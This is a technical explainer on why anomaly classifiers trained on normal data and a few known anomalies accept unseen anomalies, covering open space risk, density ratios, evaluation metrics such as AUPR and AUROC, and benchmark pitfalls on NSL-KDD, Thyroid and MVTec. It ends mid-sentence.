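# Why anomaly classifiers accept unseen anomalies, and the trade-off with fitting the training data

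## Learning from normal data and a few known anomalies

Anomaly detection is the branch of machine learning for finding observations that do not fit an established pattern, such as fraudulent payments, damaged factory parts or network intrusions. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Because anomalies are defined only by not being normal, they need not have anything in common with one another, and no list of examples can cover them all.

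A classifier trained on normal data and a few known anomalies often learns to recognise those anomalies but accepts new kinds as normal. This happens partly because the training objective places no constraint on inputs that resemble neither class. Neural networks also tend to stay confident far from their training data, and classifiers that respond only near their training data are hard to fit when the inputs have many dimensions.

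A monitor that watches a company's network traffic might be trained on ordinary connections and recordings of one kind of attack, denial of service, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until it can no longer answer real users. Once in use, the monitor will also meet other attacks, such as an intruder probing the network for weak points, logging in from outside without permission, or turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment in *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, using NSL-KDD, a public dataset for intrusion detection. They trained only on normal traffic and denial of service, and tested on the other attacks as well. Denial of service is the seen anomaly, and the other attacks are unseen anomalies. Rejecting a connection means classifying it as anomalous, and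 accepting it means classifying it as normal.

### What the training data contain

The operator could discard the recorded attacks and train on normal traffic alone. According to Ruff and colleagues, this approach, usually called "unsupervised", is the most common because labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do rarely represent every kind of anomaly. Usually, nobody has checked the "normal" data. Developers assume that most of it is normal, but it may well contain undetected attacks.

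Still, throwing away known attacks wastes information. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark by Han and colleagues in which methods given as little as 1% labelled anomalies beat unsupervised ones.

At the other extreme, if the operator had representative samples of every attack the network will ever face, the task would be ordinary two-class classification. Ruff and colleagues would not count it as anomaly detection in the strict sense.

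The network monitor falls between these cases: it has labels for some anomalies, but nobody claims they represent the rest. Papers disagree about what to call this. "Supervised" fits because the training set has labelled examples of both classes and an ordinary two-class method can use them, but "semi-supervised" also fits because the labels cover only a small part of the data and few of the possible anomalies. Lau, Seck and colleagues chose "supervised" and said that the semi-supervised version uses the same method, since the developer assumes that the unlabelled data is mostly normal. Two years later, a paper with the same first author, by Lau, Zhou and colleagues, called the task "semi-supervised".

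Some older work uses "semi-supervised" for training on normal data alone, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues call confusing terminology in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019). They found that most methods under that name used labelled normal samples but no labelled anomalies. *Deep Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) keeps the older usage and offers a third name, "weakly supervised", for learning from a few labelled anomalies. Because the terms vary between papers, checking what the training set contained is more reliable than going by the name.

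### Scores, regions and risk

An engineer describes each connection by a list of numbers, such as its duration or the count of failed logins. Each connection becomes a point $x$ in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ and accepts the connection if the score exceeds a threshold. (A high score means "normal" here; many anomaly detectors use the opposite convention.) The points it accepts form its normal region. Raising the threshold shrinks this region, so the monitor catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

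Training adjusts the function $f$ to fit the examples. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each example according to how badly the score agrees with the label $y$, and the average penalty over the $m$ training examples is the empirical risk:

$$R_E(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the $f$ that minimises this average. A classifier underfits when its loss stays high even on its training examples.

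What region ought the monitor to accept? Suppose normal traffic follows a probability density $p(x)$, high where normal connections are common and low where they are rare. For a cut-off $\tau$, the density level set is the set of points with $p(x) > \tau$. Ruff and colleagues describe it equivalently as the smallest region that still holds a chosen share $1-\alpha$ of the normal data:

$$C_\alpha = \arg\min_C \{\mathrm{vol}(C) : P(C) \ge 1-\alpha\} = \{x : p(x) > \tau_\alpha\}$$

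For a standard bell curve and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, even though the curve extends infinitely in both directions. A larger $\alpha$ gives a tighter region, which is useful when missing an anomaly has serious consequences but much less suitable when analysts already get too many alarms. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to network intrusion, treating low-density points as attacks because attacks are rarer than normal traffic.

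For any cut-off $\tau$ above zero, the level set has a finite volume below $1/\tau$, because the density exceeds $\tau$ everywhere inside it and the total probability cannot exceed 1. A normal region is closed if its volume is positive and finite, so the ideal normal region is closed. This argument assumes that normal data concentrate in a small part of the space. It does not assume the same of anomalies, which may appear anywhere.

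### Kernels, one-class machines and neural units

The density $p$ is unknown, and estimating all of it takes a great many samples. This amounts to estimating every level set when only one is needed, so several methods estimate a single region directly.

The best known of them grew out of the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent in more. The SVM places the hyperplane as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Each side of the hyperplane is a half-space, which extends forever.

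A flat boundary is often too crude, but a kernel lets the SVM draw a curved one. A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. It equals the inner product of the two inputs after mapping them into another space, usually one with more dimensions. The SVM draws a flat boundary in that space, which can be curved in the original space. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, which is close to 1 for neighbours and close to 0 for points far apart.

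A one-class SVM needs only normal data. It treats the origin of the transformed space as the second class and looks for the hyperplane that separates most of the training data from the origin and is as far from the origin as possible. With a Gaussian kernel, an input far from every training example has a similarity near 0 to all of them, so its score falls below the threshold and the classifier rejects it.

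The standard unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $z = w \cdot x + b$, and applies an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU unit is active on a half-space. Other units are active only in a strip around a hyperplane or in a ball around a centre. The closing number, as Lau, Seck and colleagues call it, is the number of half-spaces, strips or balls needed to enclose a region.

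### Open space risk

Empirical risk is an average over points for which the developer has labels. The rest of the space does not enter into it. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to put a number on what goes on out there. They worked on image recognition, where a classifier trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds may one day receive a picture of a raccoon. Open space, in their terms, is the part of the input space far from known data. Open space risk is the accepted volume in open space divided by the accepted volume overall:

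$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier accepts and 0 where it rejects, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the normal training data and the open space $O$. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) makes "far" precise by drawing a ball of radius $r$ around every normal training example. Open space is the part of $S_o$ outside all of these balls.

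Scheirer and colleagues then asked for a classifier that minimises both kinds of risk together:

$$\arg\min_{f \in H} \{\, R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \,\}$$

Here $H$ is the set of functions that the learning method can produce, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets the weight given to errors on the training data relative to accepting empty space. They presented this as the first formalisation of open set recognition, the task of recognising known classes when unknown ones may turn up in use. They had found earlier definitions only in evaluation protocols. The sum combines fitting the training data with rejecting the unknown, so a gain on one can be weighed against a loss on the other.

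A one-dimensional example shows why empirical risk is not enough on its own. Suppose the monitor records only the logarithm of the connection rate, shifted so that ordinary traffic lies around 0. The normal examples fill the interval from −1 to 1, and the denial-of-service examples lie between 3 and 4. With $r = 1$, everything outside the interval from −2 to 2 is open space. We can compare a classifier that accepts every value below 2 with one that accepts only values between −1.5 and 1.5.

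| Accepted values | Training errors | Open space risk, $S_o$ from −10 to 10 | Open space risk, $S_o$ from −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything below 2 | none | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | none | 0 | 0 |

The single cut-off and the interval both classify every training example correctly, so further training on the same examples would not distinguish them. But an intruder who opens very few connections, at −6 for example, gets past the single cut-off and is caught by the interval. Lau, Zhou and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure classifies someone with very low blood pressure as normal.

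No other choice of cut-off would rescue the one-sided classifier. On the range from −10 to 10, its open space risk never falls below two thirds. In more dimensions the half-space does worse still. Scheirer and colleagues put the training data in a ball of radius $r_y$, put a larger ball of radius $r_o$ around that, and count the shell between the two as open space. For a half-space whose boundary runs through the common centre, the risk is

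$$1 - \left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions and an outer ball only twice as wide as the inner one, that already comes to 0.999. Training on normal data alone is no protection by itself, since a one-class SVM without a curved kernel accepts a half-space too. The remedy Scheirer and colleagues proposed was to add a second hyperplane parallel to the first, which in one dimension turns the cut-off into an interval.

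A classifier can minimise both terms of the combined objective and still be useless. If it accepts only a tiny ball around each normal training example, its empirical risk and open space risk are both zero, but it rejects nearly all new normal traffic. The two terms conflict only when the functions in $H$ are too limited to follow the normal data closely, as half-spaces are. Otherwise, a region that is too tight causes errors on new normal data, which neither term measures. Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on a sum of scores that decay with distance from the training data can make open space risk arbitrarily low, but warned that at such a threshold the classifier may hardly generalise at all.

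The measure also depends on the choice of $r$ and $S_o$, as the table shows, and it counts volume without considering how often real anomalies occur in a given place. Scheirer and colleagues justify this by the principle of indifference, since far from all data there is no reason to think one label more likely than another. They call their formula only one theoretical possibility. A more awkward problem is that distance in the raw input does not always match difference in kind. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a cat of similar fur and colour than cats of different breeds are to each other. A classifier trained on cats could therefore have zero open space risk in pixel space and still accept that dog.

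### The same problem in AI alignment

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have described much the same problem using burritos as an example. In the talk *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start*, the speaker asks for a way to classify five example burritos that "covers as little area as possible" but still leaves room for a new burrito that is not a molecular copy of an old one. *Open-Category Classification*, a post that starts from this passage, proposes a loss function with three terms: the usual training loss, a penalty for complexity, and another penalty that grows with the share of the input space assigned to known classes. This is close to the objective of Scheirer and colleagues, except that it penalizes accepted volume near the data as well as far from it. The post reports no experiments and acknowledges that computing the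 volume exactly is intractable for images.

The Alignment Forum entry *conservative concept* explains why more negative examples may not help. A system that has learned to avoid burritos poisoned with botulinum may still accept one with ricin, and a system trained on both poisons may accept one laced with radioactive iodine. The hope is to learn a concept that fits tightly around the positive examples instead. The entry proposes applying this tight fit to the causes of what the system observes rather than to the images, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one.

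## How fit and rejection are measured

To test whether a classifier rejects anomalies unlike any in its training set, researchers take a dataset with several labelled kinds of anomaly, train on normal data and one of those kinds, and then test on all of them. They score each kind separately by how well the classifier tells it from fresh normal data. Lau, Seck and colleagues used this design in their network experiment.

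Scores on the training data measure fit, and scores on kinds of anomaly held out of training measure how well the classifier rejects unseen anomalies. A high score on new examples of the kinds seen in training means that the classifier fitted its training data and generalizes to similar cases.

### The datasets

Three datasets come up repeatedly in the experiments discussed later. Lau, Zhou and colleagues give these sizes, after preparation for a neural network:

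| Dataset | Normal data | Kinds of anomaly | Numbers per input | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | ordinary network connections | denial of service, probe, remote access, privilege escalation | 119 | about 70,000 |
| Thyroid | patients with a normal thyroid gland | hyperfunction, subnormal function | 21 | about 4,000 |
| MVTec | objects without defects | cracks, scratches, contamination and others, depending on the object | 1,024 | 200 to 400 per object |

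Each connection in NSL-KDD takes 119 numbers, partly because a categorical feature such as the protocol needs one column for each possible value. The dataset is a revised version of KDD Cup 99, which comes from a 1999 competition, so its attacks are decades old.

MVTec consists of photographs of pills, zippers, leather and other objects, and each object needs its own classifier. Both papers pass each photograph through DINOv2, an image model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures, and train on the 1,024 numbers it produces rather than on the pixels. An anomaly's distance from the normal data is therefore measured in DINOv2's features, and may not match how different the photographs look.

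Tests on the same dataset can differ between papers. Lau, Seck and colleagues trained on hyperfunction in the Thyroid dataset and held back subnormal function, while Lau, Zhou and colleagues did the reverse. In the text of the later paper, the seen attack in NSL-KDD is remote access, described as having the fewest training examples, but the results tables mark privilege escalation as the seen attack. The tables are probably right, since privilege escalation is by far the rarest attack in the test data.

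For MVTec, Lau, Zhou and colleagues used the alphabetically first defect as the seen kind. They had so few examples of it that they trained on all of them and had none left for testing. They also merged the remaining defects of each object into a single unseen class, so the score on that class could be good even if the classifier always missed one of the defects.

### Precision, recall and their average

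A detector can rank test inputs from most to least suspicious. The user then picks a cutoff and treats every input above it as anomalous. Precision is the share of inputs above the cutoff that really are anomalies. Recall is the share of all anomalies that are above the cutoff. Moving the cutoff down the list raises recall but usually lowers precision.

Researchers usually compute the AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, as average precision, for which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the formula

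$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{j} (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall after the $j$-th distinct score from the top. If no two inputs have the same score, this amounts to going down the list, noting the precision at each anomaly, and averaging those values.

Suppose a detector ranks ten connections as follows, from most to least suspicious. S is a seen anomaly, U is an unseen anomaly, and N is a normal connection.

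S S N N N N N U N U

To score the unseen anomalies alone, we delete both S's, which leaves N N N N N U N U. At the first U, one of the six connections so far is an anomaly, and at the second U, two of eight are. The score is the average of 1/6 and 2/8, which is 0.21. The table's other measures are explained below.

| Measure | Seen only | Unseen only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of anomalies in the list | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
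| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| False alarms at 95% recall | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Missed anomalies at 95% acceptance of normal data | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The detector ranks both unseen anomalies below at least five of the six normal connections. An analyst who looked only at the pooled average precision would miss this failure, because at 0.69 it is well above the share of anomalies.

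The same thing happens with real data when one kind of anomaly is much more common than the rest. In the test set that Lau, Seck and colleagues used for NSL-KDD, denial of service makes up almost 60% of attacks and privilege escalation about 0.5%. One of their networks scored 0.877 on all attacks together but 0.180 on remote access, which is worse than guessing.

Average precision also depends on which class is treated as positive, meaning the one to find. If we reverse the list of unseen anomalies and search for normal connections instead, average precision rises from 0.21 to 0.62, although the ranking is otherwise unchanged. Lau, Seck and colleagues call normal data the positive class in their text, because their units respond to it, but treat anomalies as the positive class when they compute results. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, reports the score with each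 class as positive and combines the two in a harmonic mean.

### Why scores for different anomalies are not comparable

A random ranking has, on average, the same precision everywhere in the list, equal to the share of anomalies. On a large test set its average precision therefore comes out close to that share. (In a short list luck plays a bigger part. With two anomalies among eight inputs, a random order averages 0.43, so the 0.21 above is even worse than it looks.)

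On NSL-KDD, Lau, Zhou and colleagues give these values for a random ranking:

| Attack | AUPR of a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 |
| Remote access | 0.218 |
| Probe | 0.197 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.007 |

A detector that scores 0.40 is worse than guessing on denial of service attacks, but on privilege escalation the same score would be more than fifty times that of a random ranking. We can compare two detectors on the same attack and test set, but comparing raw scores between attacks means very little. Privilege escalation attacks are rare in their test data, whereas defective objects outnumber normal ones in most MVTec test sets. A random ranking there scores above 0.5 for nearly every object and above 0.8 for one, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds.

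A common alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs above the cut. If $S^+$ is the anomaly score of a randomly drawn anomaly and $S^-$ that of a randomly drawn normal input, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

A random ranking gets an AUROC of 0.5 no matter how rare the anomalies are, so AUROC is easier to compare between attacks. *OpenMIBOOD* uses it as its primary measure. Lau, Zhou and colleagues preferred AUPR because, they say, AUROC tends to give over-optimistic scores.

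Suppose seven of 1,000 connections are attacks, and 50 normal connections rank above all seven. The AUROC is high, at 0.95, but the average precision is only 0.07 because an analyst working down the list has to check 50 harmless connections before reaching the first attack. If 431 of the 1,000 connections are attacks instead, and about 5% of the normal connections again rank above them all, the AUROC is still 0.95 but the average precision rises to 0.82.

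Average precision is closer to what matters to an analyst if attacks are as common in the test set as they are in use, but they seldom are. An attack that makes up 43% of the test data may be far rarer on a live network, which would lower precision. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* therefore reports average precision separately for each proportion of anomalies.

### One cut instead of all of them

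AUPR and AUROC summarise performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, a related field that looks for inputs unlike a model's training data, therefore often also report the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). They compute it in two different ways.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems trained by reinforcement learning, sets the threshold so that at least 95% of anomalies score above it, then measures the share of normal inputs that also score above it (the false alarm rate). *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal data, then measures the share of anomalies it also accepts. *OpenMIBOOD* also uses normal data to set the threshold. Under both conventions, lower is better and a detector that guesses at random gets about 0.95.

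Otherwise the two numbers can differ considerably. In the list of ten connections, the pooled result is 1.00 when the cut is set to catch the anomalies, because the lowest-ranked anomaly is below every normal connection. It is 0.50 when the cut is set to accept the normal data, because the detector then catches both seen anomalies but misses both unseen ones.

An operator who expects new kinds of attack can realistically set the threshold only from normal traffic, which they already have. Setting it to catch 95% of unseen attacks would require examples of those attacks, and an operator who had them could have used them for training.

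A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, three of the detectors had poor FPR95 overall, even though their AUROC was useful for some kinds of anomaly.

### Ranking and confidence

AUPR and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network outputs the probability that a connection is normal, and gives 0.99 to every normal connection and 0.98 to every attack. Both measures are 1.00 because every normal connection scores higher than every attack. But with the obvious cut-off of 0.5, the network accepts all the attacks.

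Lau, Seck and colleagues tested equality separators on artificial two-dimensional data. These classifiers accept points close to a hyperplane and reject those on either side. With one type of hidden unit, the networks had a perfect AUPR on a kind of anomaly missing from the training data. In about half of them, the anomalies were more than eight times as far from the hyperplane as the normal data. Even so, the output for those anomalies stayed above 0.5, on a scale where high means normal, so a user would have needed a higher cut-off to benefit from the ranking.

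A network's confidence on strange inputs therefore does not determine how it ranks them. A network may be 98% confident that a strange input is normal and still rank it as more suspicious than every ordinary one. It may also have low confidence on all inputs and rank them badly. Open space risk is a property of the accepted region, so it also depends on the cut-off, and the same network can have a high or low risk without any change in its ranking.

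### Telling underfitting from failure to reject

A low AUPR on unseen anomalies has two possible explanations. The classifier may underfit, in which case it needs better training or more flexibility. Or it may fit the training data well but accept too much of the space outside it, which more training on the same examples will not fix.

The AUPR on the training data is needed to separate these explanations. If the training AUPR is poor, the classifier is underfitting. If the training AUPR is good but the unseen AUPR is poor, the classifier fails to reject unseen anomalies.

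On MVTec, Lau, Seck and colleagues found that their classifiers built from local units ended training with a high error and an AUPR below 0.55 on the training data. They took this as a sign of underfitting. On the artificial data, networks with three hidden layers reached a training AUPR above 0.97 but generally did worse on the unseen anomalies than networks with two. They concluded that the deeper networks had overfitted to the seen anomalies.

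A high score on test anomalies can also mislead when the fit to the training data is poorer. On the same artificial data, local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, scored a perfect 1.00 on the test anomalies but only 0.84 on the training data. Lau, Seck and colleagues judged its boundary to be bad, but its faults presumably did not matter where the test anomalies lay.

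The random baseline for training AUPR is the share of anomalies in the training set, so no fixed value marks the onset of underfitting. A classifier can also rank all its training examples correctly, and so have a perfect AUPR, while the loss that training minimises is still high, for instance if its outputs for the two classes barely differ. It is therefore safer to check the training loss as well.

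New examples of the seen kinds of anomaly provide an extra check. If a classifier does well on its training data but badly on new examples of a kind of attack it was trained on, such as denial of service, it has an ordinary problem with generalisation. Lau, Zhou and colleagues could not run this check on MVTec because they had used all of its seen anomalies in training.

### What the test cannot settle

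Developers normally tune a model on a validation set, labelled data kept out of training. But as Lau, Seck and colleagues point out, a validation set in anomaly detection has no information about unseen anomalies, because any anomalies it covered would no longer be unseen. Lau, Zhou and colleagues used validation data containing normal examples, seen anomalies and artificial ones. They found that AUPR on this data was usually perfect, even when AUPR on unseen anomalies was low.

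This makes it tempting to try many settings and keep the one that does best on the test anomalies. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) measured how much luck can contribute to such results by giving detectors with no skill up to 41 attempts at each time series, such as a set of sensor readings. With one attempt, such a detector reached 90% of the best real method's score on at most 12% of the series, whatever the metric or benchmark. When only the best of 41 attempts counted, several metrics became badly inflated. AUROC and similar metrics were among the first and worst affected, while those based on precision and recall took the most attempts to inflate. But on the hardest benchmark, even one of these put no-skill detectors near the top on a quarter of the series. Experiments like those on NSL-KDD differ in many ways from time series, so these rates do not carry over to them, but the result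 gives some independent support for preferring AUPR to AUROC.

The choice of seen anomaly can matter more than the choice of metric. In the experiments of Lau, Seck and colleagues, an ordinary network trained with denial of service as the seen attack scored 0.739 on probes. In the tables of Lau, Zhou and colleagues, an ordinary network trained with privilege escalation instead scored 0.180 on probes, slightly below the random value. The networks also differed in size, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole gap. Still, Lau, Seck and colleagues had expected denial of service to help with probes, because the two are similar, and to help little with the other attacks. Since an "unseen" anomaly can closely resemble the seen one, a fair test would train on each kind of anomaly in turn, but both papers use only one choice for each dataset.

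Lau, Zhou and colleagues also ran each experiment only three times. For one classifier on Thyroid, the standard deviation across runs was 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average is a poor predictor of another run's result.

Dataset names also do not always identify the same data. *Supplementary Material for ADBench*, which accompanies the benchmark by Han and colleagues, describes a thyroid dataset with six features instead of 21. ADBench also resamples small datasets up to 1,000 examples and cuts large ones down to 10,000. Its supplement calls most public datasets "relatively small and simple", so the benchmark adds ten that are more complex, made from images and text. The median share of anomalies across its 57 datasets is 5%, far below the share of denial-of-service attacks in the NSL-KDD test data.

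Even a crude method can look good on a simple dataset. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) demonstrates this with Quantiles, a deliberately basic algorithm that gets seemingly convincing results although it cannot detect certain types of anomaly. An average over datasets can hide this failure, just as a pooled score hides a missed attack. The paper recommends that researchers evaluate the whole process, including how they prepare the data and choose settings, and that they group applications into scenarios with similar requirements.

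Labels can also be wrong. In time series, *PaAno* (2026) describes benchmarks where some points labelled anomalous look exactly like normal ones, so a detector could find them only by luck. It also criticises point adjustment, a scoring rule that credits a detector with finding a whole anomalous stretch if it flags a single point there. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared over twenty metrics and found that they differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they distinguish real detectors from random guessing. Average precision on separate inputs avoids point adjustment, but wrong labels still affect it.

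## Why separating two known classes leaves unseen anomalies accepted

A detector trained on normal data and one kind of anomaly could still accept many other kinds, even with unlimited examples of both classes and a learning method that always found the classifier with the fewest errors. This is because two-class training compares how common an input is among normal data with how common it is among the seen anomalies, without requiring it to be common among normal data.

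### The best two-class classifier

Let $p(x)$ be the density of normal data and $q(x)$ the density of the seen anomalies. A share $s$ of all inputs is normal, and the remaining $1-s$ are seen anomalies. A classifier that accepts a region $A$ makes an error whenever a normal input falls outside $A$ or an anomaly falls inside it. Its error rate is therefore

$$\int_{\text{outside }A} s\,p(x)\,dx + \int_A (1-s)\,q(x)\,dx \;=\; s + \int_A \big[(1-s)\,q(x) - s\,p(x)\big]\,dx$$

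On the right, $s$ is the error rate of a classifier that rejects everything, and the bracket gives the change from accepting each point. The error is lowest when $A$ contains exactly the points where the bracket is negative, so the best classifier accepts $x$ when

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} > \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-s}{s}$$

Statisticians call this the Bayes classifier. Minimising the error rate directly is computationally intractable, so developers often minimise the hinge loss instead, which is $\max(0,\, 1-y f(x))$ with $y=1$ for normal data and $y=-1$ for anomalies. Lau, Zhou and colleagues prove that the Bayes classifier also minimises the expected hinge loss, so training still aims for the same classifier.

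The ideal normal region is the density level set, which is defined by a threshold on $p$ alone, whereas two-class training thresholds $p/q$. The two are equivalent when $q$ is constant, meaning that the seen anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space, but anomalies from one kind of attack or one disease are unlikely to be spread that way.

### When both densities are tiny

Suppose normal data follow a standard bell curve centred at 0, the seen anomalies follow the same curve centred at 4, and both classes are equally common. The logarithm of the density ratio is

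$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-4)^2}{2} = 8 - 4x$$

With equal shares $\rho = 1$, so the classifier accepts everything below $x = 2$.

| $x$ | Normal density | Density of seen anomalies | Odds for "normal" | Best two-class classifier | Level set holding 95% of normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | $6.1\times10^{-9}$ | $7.7\times10^{-23}$ | $7.9\times10^{13}$ | accepts | rejects |
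| −3 | 0.0044 | $9.1\times10^{-12}$ | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | accepts | rejects |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00013 | 3,000 | accepts | accepts |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.24 | 0.018 | rejects | rejects |

Only about one normal input in a billion lies below −6, yet the odds in favour of "normal" there are $e^{32}$, far higher than at 0, where normal data are most common. The calculation is correct if every input must belong to one of the two known classes, because −6 is even less plausible for the seen anomalies than for normal data. It fails when an input belongs to neither class. Lau, Zhou and colleagues call this "false negative modeling", a false negative being an anomaly that the detector misses. Their patient with very low blood pressure corresponds to the input at −6.

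A stricter cut-off does not help, because to reject −6 the user would have to require odds above $e^{32}$, and the classifier would then reject practically all normal data as well. A cluster of unseen anomalies around −6 would rank as more normal than nearly every normal input, so the AUPR for detecting them would be close to its minimum.

More data of the same two kinds does not help either. A million normal examples have only about a one in a thousand chance of including a value below −6, so with a realistic training set, the classifier's output there depends on the learning method rather than the data. With unlimited data, the training objective would lead the classifier to accept these values. Rejecting everything below −6 would raise the error rate by about $5\times10^{-10}$, because the classifier would wrongly reject a few normal inputs and catch almost no seen anomalies.

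The outcome depends on how quickly the two densities fall. If the seen anomalies are still centred at 4 but have a standard deviation of 2, their density falls more slowly than that of normal data. The best classifier accepts only values between about −4.3 and 1.7, so it rejects −6. Adding artificial anomalies spread uniformly over the space has a similar effect because it keeps the denominator of the ratio from vanishing. When both classes are bell-shaped with the same spread in every direction, the log ratio is linear in any number of dimensions, so the classifier accepts a half-space.

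Results on NSL-KDD fit this account. Lau, Zhou and colleagues trained an ordinary network with privilege escalation as the seen attack. It scored an AUPR of 0.609 on new examples of that attack, far above random, so it had clearly learned to recognise the seen anomaly. On two unseen attacks, denial of service and probes, it did worse than random, scoring only 0.345 on denial of service. On remote access, also unseen, it scored 0.543, more than twice the random value. This pattern is expected if some unseen attacks fall on the accepted side of the boundary and others on the rejected side. But the experiment did not measure the densities, so it cannot show that the density ratio caused the low scores.

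### When the two classes touch

Lau, Zhou and colleagues describe a second problem, which concerns how well a network can learn the boundary between the two known classes. They look at the expected label at each point,

$$f_P(x) = \frac{s\,p(x) - (1-s)\,q(x)}{s\,p(x) + (1-s)\,q(x)}$$

This function lies between −1 and 1, and the best classifier accepts the points where it is positive. If the two classes overlap, the function can change gradually from one class to the other. If they touch without overlapping, it equals 1 throughout the normal class and −1 throughout the anomalies, so it jumps at the border, even when both densities fade smoothly to zero there.

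A ReLU network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump. According to the paper's Proposition 1, every continuous function differs from $f_P$ by at least 1 somewhere. If a continuous function has value $v$ at a point on the border, its gap from $f_P$ is close to $|1-v|$ just inside the normal class, where $f_P$ is 1, and close to $|1+v|$ just inside the anomalies, where $f_P$ is −1. These two values add up to at least 2, so one of them is at least 1.

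This gap is a distance between two functions, and it is a poor guide to how many inputs the network misclassifies. In one of the paper's examples, inputs lie between 0 and 1, with the seen anomalies in the left half and normal data in the right half. Both densities are triangles that fall to zero at 0.5. The straight line $f(x) = x - 0.5$ differs from the target by almost 1 near the border, but it makes no errors because it is negative for every seen anomaly and positive for every normal input.

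The hinge loss penalises every score between −1 and 1, even if its sign is correct. A steeper line removes most of this penalty. With a slope of 100, only 0.08% of inputs have any loss.

The paper connects the gap to classification error through its Theorem 1, which puts an upper limit on the excess error rate, meaning the error rate beyond that of the best classifier:

$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; 4c_0\big(k\tau + \lVert f-f_P\rVert_\infty\big)^{r+1}$$

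Here $\lVert f-f_P\rVert_\infty$ is the largest gap between $f$ and $f_P$, while $k$ and $\tau$ describe a smoothed step function applied to the network's output. The constants $c_0$ and $r$ come from an assumption about how often the target is close to zero: for every $t>0$, the share of inputs with $|f_P(x)|\le t$ is at most $c_0t^r$. Since $f_P$ always lies between −1 and 1, setting $t=1$ covers all inputs, so $c_0$ must be at least 1. With a gap of at least 1, the limit is at least 4, so the theorem guarantees nothing here because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

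Lau, Zhou and colleagues conclude that "the Bayes classifier cannot be effectively learned" without synthetic anomalies, but an upper limit on the error cannot establish this, because the error could still be low without a guarantee. Their appendix describes a target that stays away from zero as favourable for classification, and a target that takes only the values 1 and −1 is as far from zero as possible. A network might still classify examples very close to the border poorly. That would not directly explain why it accepts unseen anomalies far from both classes, so the density ratio is the stronger of the paper's two arguments.

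### Letting labels refine a model of normal data

Two-class training ignores how common an input is among normal data, so one alternative is to model the normal data first and use the labelled anomalies only to adjust that model. Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues advocated this approach in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2013). They argued that methods built on a two-class classifier are likely to miss new kinds of anomaly, even when they also learn from unlabelled data.

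Their starting point was support vector data description (SVDD), a relative of the one-class SVM. It looks for a small ball, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, that encloses most of the data in the space to which the kernel maps them. An input outside the ball is an anomaly. Their own method, called SSAD, adds labels to this problem:

$$\min_{R,\gamma,c,\xi,\xi^*}\; R^2 - \kappa\gamma + \eta_u\sum_i \xi_i + \eta_l\sum_j \xi^*_j$$

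Unlabelled points, which the method assumes are mostly normal, should lie inside the ball. Points labelled normal should lie inside it by a margin $\gamma$, and labelled anomalies should lie outside by the same margin. The terms $\xi_i$ and $\xi^*_j$ measure how far each point violates its condition, and the constants $\kappa$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_l$ set the weight of each part. For a labelled point with label $y_j$ and image $\phi(x_j)$ in the kernel's space, the condition is

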